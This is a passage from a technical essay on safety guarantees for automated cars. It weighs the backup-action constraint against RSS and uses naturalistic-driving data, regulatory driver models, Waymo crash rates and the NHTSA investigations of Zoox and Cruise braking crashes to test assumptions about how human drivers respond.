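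Inala and colleagues used the same backup action and backup set in their simulations of merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. RSS, by contrast, needs separate definitions for cars driving in the same direction, cars driving towards each other, sideways movement, and routes that cross or join. Routes that cross or join were particularly difficult. To a car on the main road, a car approaching from a side road seems to be moving sideways at great speed, so the ordinary rules would make the car with priority slow down. Where routes of different shapes overlap, the rules can even require a car to follow two routes at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to add definitions for such places.

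RSS defines when a situation is dangerous and how a driver must then respond. Otherwise the driver may do anything, so RSS does not list permitted actions in the way the criticism suggests. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. The backup-action constraint has much the same structure, since the robot is free until its next action would lead to an unrecoverable state. RSS also covers much more than lane changes, including oncoming traffic, junctions and right of way.

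Inala and colleagues' method is simple partly because they chose simple tasks. They needed other backup actions for the highway and for the no-stop zone at the intersection. A designer who went on to add backup actions for tunnels, level crossings and roads without a shoulder would also end up with a list of situations. The backup set would need similar attention, because cyclists and pedestrians avoid accidents differently from drivers.

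The Safety Force Field is a better comparison than RSS because it already covers many arrangements of cars with a single principle and one safety procedure for each kind of road user. Inala and colleagues do not discuss it.

Both approaches need a figure for how hard people brake, but they use it differently. In RSS the figure is part of a rule, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set it. If a driver brakes less than the rule requires, there may be a crash, but the robot has still met its obligations under RSS. In the backup-action constraint the figure is a prediction, and if it is wrong, the guarantee does not apply. The designer must also be right that people expect the robot's backup action. RSS requires only that drivers be ready for braking up to b_max.

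Inala and colleagues are therefore right that a designer using their definition has less to write down. But finding out whether drivers brake at 3 m/s² in an emergency is harder than writing a rule requiring it.

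## How quickly and how hard people respond

The best evidence on how drivers behave just before a collision comes from naturalistic studies, in which volunteers drive for months with cameras and sensors in their cars. The largest of these, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded more than 3,000 people at six sites in the United States. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) combined SHRP 2's rear-end crashes and near-crashes with others from commercial cars, trucks and buses in the United States and Africa. A near-crash is an event that required a sudden evasive maneuver, typically braking at more than 4.9 m/s² (half the acceleration of gravity).

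Drivers braked in 309 of the 323 events analysed (96%), sometimes while also steering. Four drivers only steered. The other ten did nothing, and all of them crashed.

This supports the assumption that people use the backup action, but the sample leaves out the drivers least likely to use it. Markkula and colleagues excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away from the road when the danger peaked or the cars hit, and 13 in which the driver's eyes had been closed shortly before. They suspect that drivers who look away until impact account for many of the crashes in which police reports record no evasive action.

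The sample also can't show how often drivers fail to respond, because almost a third of its 323 events were crashes. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) counted 119 crashes and 3,669 near-crashes among the SHRP 2 rear-end events, so only about 3% were crashes. If a tenth of the drivers who crash do nothing, as in the sample, roughly 0.3% of all drivers in such emergencies do nothing. The figure doubles if the 11 drivers who were looking away also crashed without responding. It could be higher still, because Engström and colleagues found no response in 5 of the 60 events they examined closely, and 4 of those 5 ended without a crash.

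### Why no single reaction time fits

Engineers often describe a driver's response delay with one number. Green's influential 2000 review gives 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for a danger the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses 2.5 seconds for its simulated drivers, a figure from government guidelines. *Analytic Assessment of Collision Avoidance Systems and Driver Dynamic Performance* (McLaughlin, 2007) describes collision-warning algorithms that use an assumed response time and braking rate to calculate when to alert a driver.

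Markkula and colleagues argue that no such number exists, because drivers mostly respond to *looming*, the growth of the other vehicle's image as it gets closer. When the car ahead starts to brake, its image hardly grows at first. The growth speeds up as the gap closes. Dividing the image's rate of growth by its size gives approximately

closing speed ÷ distance,

which is one divided by the time left until contact if the closing speed stays the same. Most drivers braked soon after this ratio reached 0.2 per second, when contact was five seconds away.

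Of the 142 drivers who looked back at the road after the ratio passed 0.2, all but one braked within a second, and the average delay was 0.42 seconds. Of the other 122 drivers, who had their eyes on the road as the danger grew, 16% braked before the ratio reached 0.2, 66% within a second afterwards, and 18% later.

Brake lights explain little of this timing. In 59% of the events they were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they never came on. When they came on during that look, the driver usually braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six.

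Foot movement also explains little of the delay. In 92% of the events where Markkula and colleagues could time both, drivers began braking within half a second of their first visible reaction, such as a change of posture or expression. Most of the delay therefore comes before the driver recognises the danger.

Some of the drivers who were slowest to respond had good reason to expect that they would not need to brake. In the video recordings, Markkula and colleagues saw cars signal to leave a motorway and then stop in the lane, and a car stopped on a ramp in front of a driver who was trying to merge. In such cases the driver expects the vehicle ahead to move on, and so discounts the early signs that it won't.

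Engström and colleagues, who work at the self-driving car company Waymo, turned this idea into a formula. The clock starts at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expects, for example when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. The *ramp-up time* is how long it then takes until the danger is unmistakable, which in rear-end conflicts they define as the moment when the image of the car ahead grows at 0.05 radians per second. Fitted to 36 crashes and near-crashes, the formula is

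response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

They compared it with four simulator experiments in which a vehicle overtook the participant and then braked unexpectedly.

| Participants | Time gap when the vehicle ahead braked | Its braking rate | Average response time | Prediction of Engström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in cars | 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 48 in trucks | 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
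| 20 in cars | 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 8 in cars | 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The formula accounts for 62% of the variation among these averages, and the looming model of Markkula and colleagues accounts for 73%. There are only four averages, and the longest is also long partly because those eight people were looking at a display when the braking began. The naturalistic data could make drivers in general look slow, because drivers who respond early may avoid a near-crash and so never enter the sample. Simulator studies avoid this problem because they record everybody, and they show the same pattern.

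*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also treats braking as a response to looming rather than as an action that follows a fixed reaction time. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a simulated driver with human data and finds that people brake later when the gap is longer. When the researchers removed the minimum level of looming that the simulated driver could detect, it braked too early at long gaps.

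The response delay in the backup-action constraint therefore depends on the gap the robot leaves. In the earlier example, a robot 1.8 metres wide drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with a person 36.7 metres behind it. That gap was enough for a person who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s². But the robot's image takes 2.9 seconds to reach the growth rate of 0.05 radians per second, so the formula predicts a response after 2.0 seconds. The person then has to brake at 4.3 m/s² to avoid a collision.

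If the gap is only 16.7 metres, the danger becomes clear sooner and the predicted response time falls to 1.2 seconds. The person has to brake at 4.7 m/s². The extra 20 metres therefore reduce the required braking by less than 0.5 m/s², because most of the extra time passes before the person responds.

Markkula and colleagues found that drivers build up their braking faster when the situation is more urgent. An attentive driver may therefore respond much later than the designer assumed and still avoid the robot by braking harder. A designer who combines the longest delay from one experiment with the weakest braking from another may be planning for a very rare driver, and the robot may seldom merge as a result. The safer way to relax this assumption is to measure delay and braking together, in the kind of encounter the robot will create.

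The time that braking takes to build up also matters. At 20 m/s, a driver whose braking rises steadily to 3 m/s² over one second travels almost 10 metres further than one who reaches that rate at once. During that second the driver brakes more weakly than a backup set with a minimum of 3 m/s² allows, so the designer has to count the build-up as part of the response delay. Trucks and buses take longer than cars to build up braking, and they also reached lower braking rates in the naturalistic data.

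### Vehicles that come from the side

At a junction it is even less clear when to start measuring response time. Engström and colleagues describe a driver on a main road who sees a car approach on a side road at constant speed. The driver can see the car long before there is any danger and expects it to yield. The first surprising evidence comes when the car is too close to the junction to stop comfortably.

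Suppose a robot approaches on the side road at 10 m/s, and comfortable braking is 3 m/s². It passes its last comfortable stopping point 16.7 metres before the junction and enters 1.7 seconds later. A driver on the main road who is travelling at 20 m/s, responds one second after the robot passes that point and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 86.7 metres to stop before the junction. The driver has no reason to brake until the robot passes its last comfortable stopping point, so measuring the response time from when the robot first came into view would include several seconds that the driver doesn't use.

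People may also respond before anything surprising happens. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that drivers often slow for a red light before the car in front of them does, so it makes little sense to measure their response time from when that car brakes.

To apply their approach to cars from the side, Engström and colleagues measure surprise with a model that predicts where the other car will be. If the model gave the car's actual position a probability P one second earlier, the surprise is s = −log P. (For continuous positions, P is a probability density.) The evidence A for an emergency then changes at the rate

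dA/dt = k·s + λA + noise,

where k sets how strongly surprise counts and λ lets old evidence fade. The simulated driver responds when A reaches 1. Engström and colleagues demonstrated this in one simulated conflict, in which a car cuts in from the next lane. That shows how the calculation works, but it says little about its accuracy at junctions.

Accounting for steering is more important when the danger comes from the side. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* covers both a side conflict and a rear-end one. Its simulated driver steers slightly later than people do and brakes slightly earlier. The rear-end data, in which 1% of drivers only steered, therefore should not be used to estimate how many would do so at junctions or in cut-ins. In the tests by Inala and colleagues, the person's backup set allowed steering but always required braking, so a driver who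 only swerves violates the assumption even if the swerve avoids a collision.

### The careful driver in regulations

Regulators also have to decide what to expect of a driver, but they use this to set a standard for automated systems. The 2021 text of UN Regulation No. 157, as reproduced by Lexploria, requires an automated lane-keeping system to handle dangers at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Later versions include two computer models of such a driver. If a model avoids a collision in simulation, that is evidence that the automated car should avoid it too. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the first model, from Japan, as based on reaction time.

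Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out how the first model responds when another car cuts in:

- It starts to perceive the cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
- It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
- It brakes only if the time to collision is less than two seconds.
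- Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

The regulation gives no source for these values. The second model uses fuzzy logic, which rates how dangerous a situation is instead of classifying danger as present or absent, so the model can brake early and gently.

Olleja and colleagues reconstructed 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which a car cut in, and replaced the original driver with each model. The first model braked later than the person in 27 cases and crashed in three of them. In four cases it did not brake at all. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the person in 28 cases. They conclude that the first model does not represent a careful driver as it should, and that the second seems overly careful.

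All 38 original drivers had avoided a crash, because the sample included only near-crashes. This favours the people somewhat, since a driver as slow as the first model might have crashed and been excluded. The effect is probably small, because only 3 of the 685 cut-ins in the initial search were crashes. The sample also excludes distracted drivers and those who steered instead of braking.

The first model's figures are unsuitable for the person behind the robot. A regulator chooses demanding figures so that the robot has to match a good driver, but the figures for the backup-action constraint must also cover poor drivers. Using the first model's figures would let the robot cut in very closely. At 20 m/s, with a response delay of 1.15 seconds and braking that rises to 7.6 m/s² in 0.6 seconds, the person needs only about 9 metres behind a robot that brakes at 4 m/s², compared with 36.7 metres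 under the earlier assumption of a one-second delay and braking at 3 m/s².

The rules that follow Regulation No. 157 rely less on fixed figures. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which cover cars that drive themselves without constant human supervision. They still require an automated car to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver (UN News, 2026). The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them in June 2026 and expects them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

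Manufacturers may have considerable freedom in applying this standard. Shortly before the vote, the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it determines the level of a careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, which allows both comparisons with a reference driver and methods based on the car's behavior. This flexibility avoids making a questionable driver model compulsory, but manufacturers could test their cars against quite different drivers.

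### Waymo's attentive driver and the assumptions standard

Waymo's reference driver, which the company calls NIEON, is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Engström and colleagues' formula gives this driver's response time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its cars with the reference driver in dangerous situations. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the formula's constant term (0.63 seconds in the published version), which has much the same effect as choosing a faster percentile of drivers. It uses a lower constant for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

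Raising the constant could also represent slower drivers, but the formula would still describe only people who were watching and alert. Of the 60 events they examined, Engström and colleagues set aside a third that did not fit the reference driver: 14 in which the driver had looked away, one in which the driver was drowsy, and five in which the driver did not respond. Leaving these drivers out is sensible when setting a standard that the robot has to meet, but they matter most when predicting what the person behind the robot will do.

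Waymo has also used models of human responses to simulate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken control of a test car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the method.

Waymo replaces the recorded movement of the car behind with a simulated response to the robot's movement, in which the driver brakes or swerves after a modelled response time. The shield has to make a similar prediction, but it does so before each action and for every driver in the backup set, whereas Waymo runs its simulation afterwards and for a typical driver.

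The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, covers assumptions of this second kind. It lists the quantities for which a safety model needs reasonable limits, including how fast other road users may be moving, how hard they may accelerate or brake, and how long they take to respond. It does not set the values of these limits, so a designer who follows it has to state a minimum braking rate for the person behind and find evidence to support it.

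### What a stronger assumption costs

The minimum braking rate in the backup set determines how many drivers the guarantee covers. Suppose drivers' emergency braking rates are normally distributed, with a median of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². Both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the robot's backup action is to brake at 4 m/s².

| Assumed minimum braking | Drivers who brake more weakly | Gap with a 1 s delay | Gap with a 2 s delay |
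|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 50% | 6 m | 23 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 5% | 27 m | 47 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 1% | 50 m | 70 m |
| 1.4 m/s² | 0.1% | 113 m | 133 m |

In most rows the gap is the difference between the two stopping distances. The 6-metre entry is a case of the kind that Koopman and colleagues found, in which the cars come closest while both are still moving. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, give the distance for that case as

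(difference in speed)² ÷ (2 × difference in braking rate).

After one second the robot is 4 m/s slower than the person and the gap has shrunk by 2 metres. The person needs another 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 metres to slow to the robot's speed.

With a one-second delay, covering 95% of drivers instead of half makes the gap more than four times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 63 metres, more than the increase from 50% to 99%. A robot that requires a 113-metre gap, or 5.6 seconds of driving, will rarely find room to merge in busy traffic. The last row is also the least reliable, because the weakest braking comes from causes such as ice and worn brakes, and there is no reason to expect a normal distribution to fit them.

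### What a small trial can prove

Testing an assumption about nearly everyone takes many people. If each person independently fails to respond adequately with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a perfect result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%. For 18 people,

(1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 15%.

Even if the shielded robot had avoided every collision with the 18 people at the keyboard, up to about one person in seven might still fail to meet the assumptions. A single failure would have raised that upper limit to 24%. Researchers would need to test 299 people without a failure to lower it to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

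Researchers cannot make up for having few participants by testing the same people repeatedly. Somebody who brakes late once will probably do so again, so ten runs with each of 18 people provide less information than one run with each of 180 people. People also learn to expect the danger, so Engström and colleagues used only each participant's first emergency when they checked their formula against the simulator experiments.

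The same difficulty arises in ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. It classifies system failures by how likely the driver and other people nearby are to avoid harm, which it calls *controllability*. Class C0 is for failures that people can control in general. In C1 at least 99% of people can avoid the harm, in C2 at least 90%, and in C3 fewer than 90%. A lower class allows less demanding safety requirements.

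The standard's guidance accepts 20 valid test runs without a failure as adequate evidence for C2. By the formula above, this shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of people can avoid the harm, which is less than the 90% that defines the class. Showing C1 with the same confidence would take 299 people, as before. Controllability is close to what the backup-action constraint assumes, but its classes are too coarse for deciding whether a robot may rely on people. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a fault that occurs once in a car's lifetime but intolerable for something a robot does every day.

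### Failures per demand and demands per hour

How much a given failure rate matters depends on how often the robot needs people to respond. Call each such occasion a *demand*. Then

collisions per hour = demands per hour × failures per demand × collisions per failure.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a 2022 EU regulation states its safety target as an accident rate per hour. A trial on people can measure only the middle factor on the right, so it cannot show on its own that a robot meets such a target.

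Even rare failures to respond add up across a fleet. The Korea Herald reports that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle relied on someone's emergency response once a week, people would need to respond 416,000 times a year. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the rough estimate for drivers who do nothing in a rear-end emergency, they would fail to respond about 1,250 times a year. A trial in which all 18 people responded still can't rule out a failure rate of 15%, which would mean about 62,000 failures a year.

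A robot that makes 20 demands a year, each with a 1% chance of failure, has an 18% chance of at least one failure that year if the demands are independent. In reality failures cluster, because an icy road weakens everyone's braking on the same morning, and low sun makes many drivers slow to notice the same danger.

The designer can reduce failures by covering more drivers or by having the robot less often leave somebody with no choice but to brake. A robot that makes this demand once in 10,000 hours, with a failure rate of 1%, has the same number of failures per hour as one that makes it once in 100 hours with a failure rate of 0.01%. Proving the second failure rate would require testing about 30,000 people without a failure. Establishing the number of demands is much easier, because the designer can count them from the robot's records.

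## When the robot's own emergency stop is the danger

When a robot makes an emergency stop, whoever is behind it has to respond. The safety guarantee covers that person only if they have allowed for this backup action, and Inala and colleagues offer no data on whether people do. They advise designers to choose the action using intuition about what drivers expect, for example from traffic rules.

### Where the proof needs people to expect the stop

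If a person follows the robot too closely for the state to be recoverable, only their own safe plan protects them. If they have not allowed for the robot's backup action r*, the stop can leave them without a safe plan, and both halves of the proof's invariant are then false. Even if they respond with an action from the backup set B, that action is not guaranteed to keep them safe.

The shield often takes r* because someone is too close, so it relies most on the person's expectations when there is the least room for error.

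The premise also makes false alarms harmless in theory, because everyone has allowed for the robot's stops, including needless ones. On a road, the robot may stop for no visible reason whenever the shield rejects a recoverable state.

People in the model allow for r* at every step, whether or not the robot has a reason to stop. Real drivers' expectations depend on what they can see. They may be ready for the car ahead to stop at a red light, but not just after the light turns green. They may also be unprepared when the robot brakes for something that only its sensors detect, or for something that isn't there.

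### How often other drivers hit automated cars from behind

The best comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles in Waymo cars with human driving in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. They read the companies' crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

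| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Car hits the one ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hits it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involves a bicyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Involves a motorcyclist | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

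(The second and third rows cover only crashes between two vehicles.)

Waymo cars very rarely run into the car ahead. Other drivers also seem to run into Waymo cars less often than into human-driven ones, but this result is based on 13 crashes, and the interval just includes no difference. More data should settle the matter soon. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the same rates, that distance would produce about 52 such crashes and narrow the interval to roughly 0.46–0.79.

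The third row leaves out crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists, which Teoh and colleagues put in a separate category even if the rider ran into the back of the car. Riders account for many of the hard-braking crashes that regulators have investigated, but the four Waymo crashes in the last two rows are too few to show how well riders cope with a robot in front of them.

Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes across all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car ahead 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common. This ratio shows that driverless cars seldom hit the car ahead, but it doesn't measure how often other drivers hit them.

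Jang considers whether abrupt braking leads to more rear-end crashes, and finds no sign of it in how the cars were moving. The automated cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. But this is weak evidence against the effect, because a car hit during a sudden stop may still be moving.

Earlier research looks less favourable. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites a study that found automated cars were more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than under human control. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), at least 191 of 322 crashes (59%) were rear-end collisions. The vehicle in front had stopped in 105 of them and was slowing down in 35.

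Rear-end crashes can make up a high share of a vehicle's crashes even when their rate is low. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo vehicles are hit from behind by one other vehicle 40% less often per mile than human drivers, but these crashes account for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. The share is higher for Waymo because it has reduced other crashes even more. This doesn't explain the comparison between autonomous and manual mode, which may reflect older software.

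*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) found that human drivers often forced Lyft's automated cars to brake harshly, while encounters with Waymo's cars required about as little braking as those between two human drivers. It still concludes that automated cars may make decisions that people don't expect, which can confuse them.

The Waymo results suggest that drivers cope at least reasonably well with how Waymo's cars normally slow and stop. Emergency stops are a small part of driving, so the results provide little evidence about them. Investigations by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), are more informative.

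### Two motorcyclists behind Zoox cars

On 28 April 2024, a test car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with a safety driver on board. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces the company's account. After the light turned green, the car entered the intersection and began to bear right. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind it and crossed from the left side of the car's lane to the right. The car braked, and the motorcycle hit the right side of its rear bumper. The rider fell and apparently scraped his hands. The report gives the car's speed as 7 mph.

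Zoox later said that its software had wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. Four days earlier, near Las Vegas, another Zoox car had braked too hard for a cyclist beside it during a slow right turn. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Platform Aeronaut gives the car's reported speed as 2 mph.

Neither stop was necessary. NHTSA pointed out in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) that both cars had braked for somebody who was not ahead of them, and that people behind could not reasonably anticipate this. The San Francisco car took account of the motorcyclist but incorrectly predicted where he was going.

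The San Francisco state was probably not recoverable, though this is a rough estimate because the public crash reports give neither the gap nor the braking rate. Suppose the motorcyclist was riding at 7 metres per second, took a second to respond and then braked at 3 m/s². He would have needed 15.2 metres to stop. The car would have needed 1.2 metres if it braked at 4 m/s², or 0.6 metres at 8 m/s². The required gap is about 14 metres in either case, and a rider weaving through traffic at an intersection was almost certainly closer than that.

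A shield with braking as its backup action would therefore have stopped the car too. Once the motorcyclist was that close, no ordinary action could have restored a 14-metre gap, so the shield would have applied r*. This is correct in the theory, where the motorcyclist is ready for the stop. In reality, he seems to have planned to pass the car while it kept moving, and the stop put it in his way. Gentler braking would have made little difference at 7 mph, but driving on would probably have avoided the crash.

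The motorcyclist near Las Vegas was accelerating, which the model allows as long as he has a safe plan. He could have met every other assumption and still hit the car because he did not expect it to stop.

Zoox took temporary measures the day after each crash. It released new software to its test fleet in July and to its driverless cars by November, and recalled the old software in March 2025. NHTSA closed the case that month. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), it concludes that Zoox cars contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users such as cyclists and motorcyclists, three of which caused injuries. Zoox reported no cases after April 2024. The company had maintained that neither fault was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm minor.

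### Cruise cars that braked because of the person behind

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had similar problems earlier. NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard because someone was approaching fast from behind, who then hit it. Safety drivers were on board in all three cases. CBS News reported that a cyclist was seriously injured in March 2022.

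When a person is approaching quickly from behind, braking usually makes a collision more likely. Suppose a robot is driving at 10 m/s and a person behind it is travelling at 15 m/s, takes a second to respond and brakes at 3 m/s². If the robot holds its speed, the person needs a gap of about 9 metres to avoid hitting it. If the robot brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the person needs 40 metres. A person 15 metres back would therefore be safe if the robot held its speed, but would hit it at a relative speed of almost 10 m/s if it braked.

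Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes of the unexpected braking. Two arose from the car's attempts to track someone close behind. The software could wrongly predict that person's path, and the sensors became less precise when the person was very near. The car could also react to a danger ahead that did not exist.

Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its US cars and said that updates to perception, prediction and planning had greatly reduced the risk. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, and presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. Both may have been right, since a car that seldom brakes without reason can still cause a crash when it does. (Cruise has since gone out of business, according to NHTSA.)

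NHTSA (2024) examined 7,632 events in which Cruise's software had braked hard, and concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, or one per 763 events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user. This ratio is not a failure rate per demand, because NHTSA counted every hard stop, including justified ones, and many probably had nobody close behind. If someone was close behind in only a tenth of the stops, the crash rate among those would be about 1.3%.

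Like robotaxis, vehicles with human drivers can stop needlessly, and NHTSA has also investigated their automatic emergency braking. For Daimler trucks, it reviewed 347 reports that might involve false activation, of which 24 included a crash and one a death.

### Remedies and their costs

Cruise and Zoox both responded by reducing false alarms. This is the most direct remedy, because it prevents unnecessary stops that drivers behind the robot would otherwise have to anticipate. But a robot that requires stronger evidence before braking will sometimes brake too late for a real danger.

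Staged braking reduces the harm of the false alarms that remain. Suppose a robot moving at 20 metres per second brakes at 2 m/s² for the first second, then at 8 m/s² if the danger proves real. If the alarm is false, the robot has lost only 2 metres per second, and a follower who has not responded is 1 metre closer. With full braking from the start, the robot would have lost 8 metres per second and the follower would be 4 metres closer.

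Staged braking is worse when the danger is real, because the car needs 39 metres to stop instead of 25. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, full braking stops the car in time, but with staged braking the car is still moving at 12 metres per second when it reaches the pedestrian. A designer could reserve immediate full braking for dangers the car has identified with confidence. Because the backup action may vary over time, the shield can check a staged stop in the same way as a simple one.

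Pulling over gets the robot out of the lane, and it worked in simulation on a highway. But it requires free space at the side, and in a city a cyclist or motorcyclist may be trying to pass through that space. The San Francisco motorcyclist was moving to the right of the Zoox car, so the car could have steered into him if it had pulled over to the right.

A signal can help only if people notice it early enough to change their plans. Brake lights come on only once the stop has begun, and the robot can rarely give an earlier signal in a real emergency. NHTSA asked Zoox what warning people outside the car would have had, and whether labels identified the car as automated. A signal also doesn't always prevent a crash. In a crash report from May 2026 reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo car was slowing to let out a passenger, with its turn signal on, when an electric bicycle ran into the back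 of it.

Signals may be more useful after the robot has stopped. NHTSA also reviewed cases in which Cruise cars had become stuck in traffic and found no crashes or injuries among them. It noted that the cars turned on their hazard lights automatically and that the risk depended heavily on where they stopped.

The robot could also check behind before it stops. The shield of Inala and colleagues applies r* without checking whether braking is the better choice. A more careful version would compare the likely results of braking and driving on, and brake for a doubtful obstacle only if the vehicle behind had room to respond. This would have helped with the false alarms at Zoox if the car had judged the motorcyclist's path correctly. That judgement can be difficult at close range, as Cruise's experience shows.

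Such a check must also work when the danger ahead is real. If a child is in the road and a cyclist is close behind, the robot should normally brake, even though the cyclist may hit it. According to Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo car braked for stopped traffic in October 2025 and a cyclist following closely on an electric bicycle ran into it. The car would have hit the traffic if it had kept going, so a better decision at the last moment could not have removed the risk of a collision. Slowing earlier and more gently might have prevented the crash.

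### The follower's duty to keep a distance

Many people would reply that the driver behind is responsible, because the law requires drivers to leave enough room. California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids following another vehicle more closely than is reasonable and prudent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their safety rules on the same principle.

This reply is partly convincing. A robot must be allowed to brake for a real danger, and a driver who stays 5 metres behind it on a fast road has created much of the risk. The rule also gives people a reason to allow for sudden stops, and the more people follow the rule, the closer the premise comes to being true.

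But the premise concerns what people actually anticipate, which a legal duty does not establish. Even a careful driver may leave a gap that is reasonable for ordinary traffic but too short for a hard stop at a green light with a clear road ahead. The rule fits even less well for motorcyclists who ride between lanes, which is legal in California and inevitably brings them close to the cars they pass.

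NHTSA concluded that Cruise and Zoox cars had contributed to crashes in which somebody else ran into them, despite the follower's duty to leave room, and it closed both investigations only after the companies had recalled their software. A court may still find the follower liable for such a crash. The duty gives a designer who uses the backup-action constraint reason to expect that many people will leave room, but the designer still has to measure how many do, including cyclists and motorcyclists.

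## Learning the assumed responses from data and revising them during an encounter

So far the designer has had to choose the person's backup set B by judgement, perhaps with a braking rate taken from a published study. The designer can instead compute the set from recordings of how people drive, and even change it while the robot is observing a particular driver.

### One calculation behind several definitions

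Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, describe a definition of safety as two functions of the current situation: a number that measures the danger, and a set of allowed actions for each driver. They show that many known definitions come from the backward reachability calculation of the worst-case model. At each step backwards in time, this calculation lowers V(x) if the following quantity is negative:

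max over r in R, min over h in H, of ∇V(x) · ẋ

R and H are the sets of actions available to the robot and the person. A designer can change the definition by shrinking these sets or by replacing the max with a min, which makes the calculation check whether any pair of actions leads to a collision.

| Definition | Robot's actions | Other driver's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case model | Any, chosen to avoid a collision | Any, chosen to cause one |
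| Overlap of forward reachable sets | Any, chosen to cause a collision | Any, chosen to cause one |
| Safety Force Field | Safety procedures, chosen to cause a collision | Safety procedures, chosen to cause one |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | One fixed braking rate | One fixed braking rate |
| Constant motion | Current speed and steering | Current speed and steering |
| Backup-action constraint | r* only | Any in B, chosen to cause a collision |

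The last row is not in their paper, but it follows from the definition of a recoverable state, which also requires both cars to come to rest. The row omits Inala and colleagues' assumption that a person who still has a safe plan need not take an action from B.

The framework shows that data could inform the choice of H, though Leung and colleagues stress that it does not determine which definition is best. In a handmade example, they let H depend on speed. At top speed, a driver can use only a fifth of the car's steering range but all of its acceleration and braking, and at the lowest speed the reverse is true. They suggest learning such limits from recordings.

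### Learning which actions drivers take

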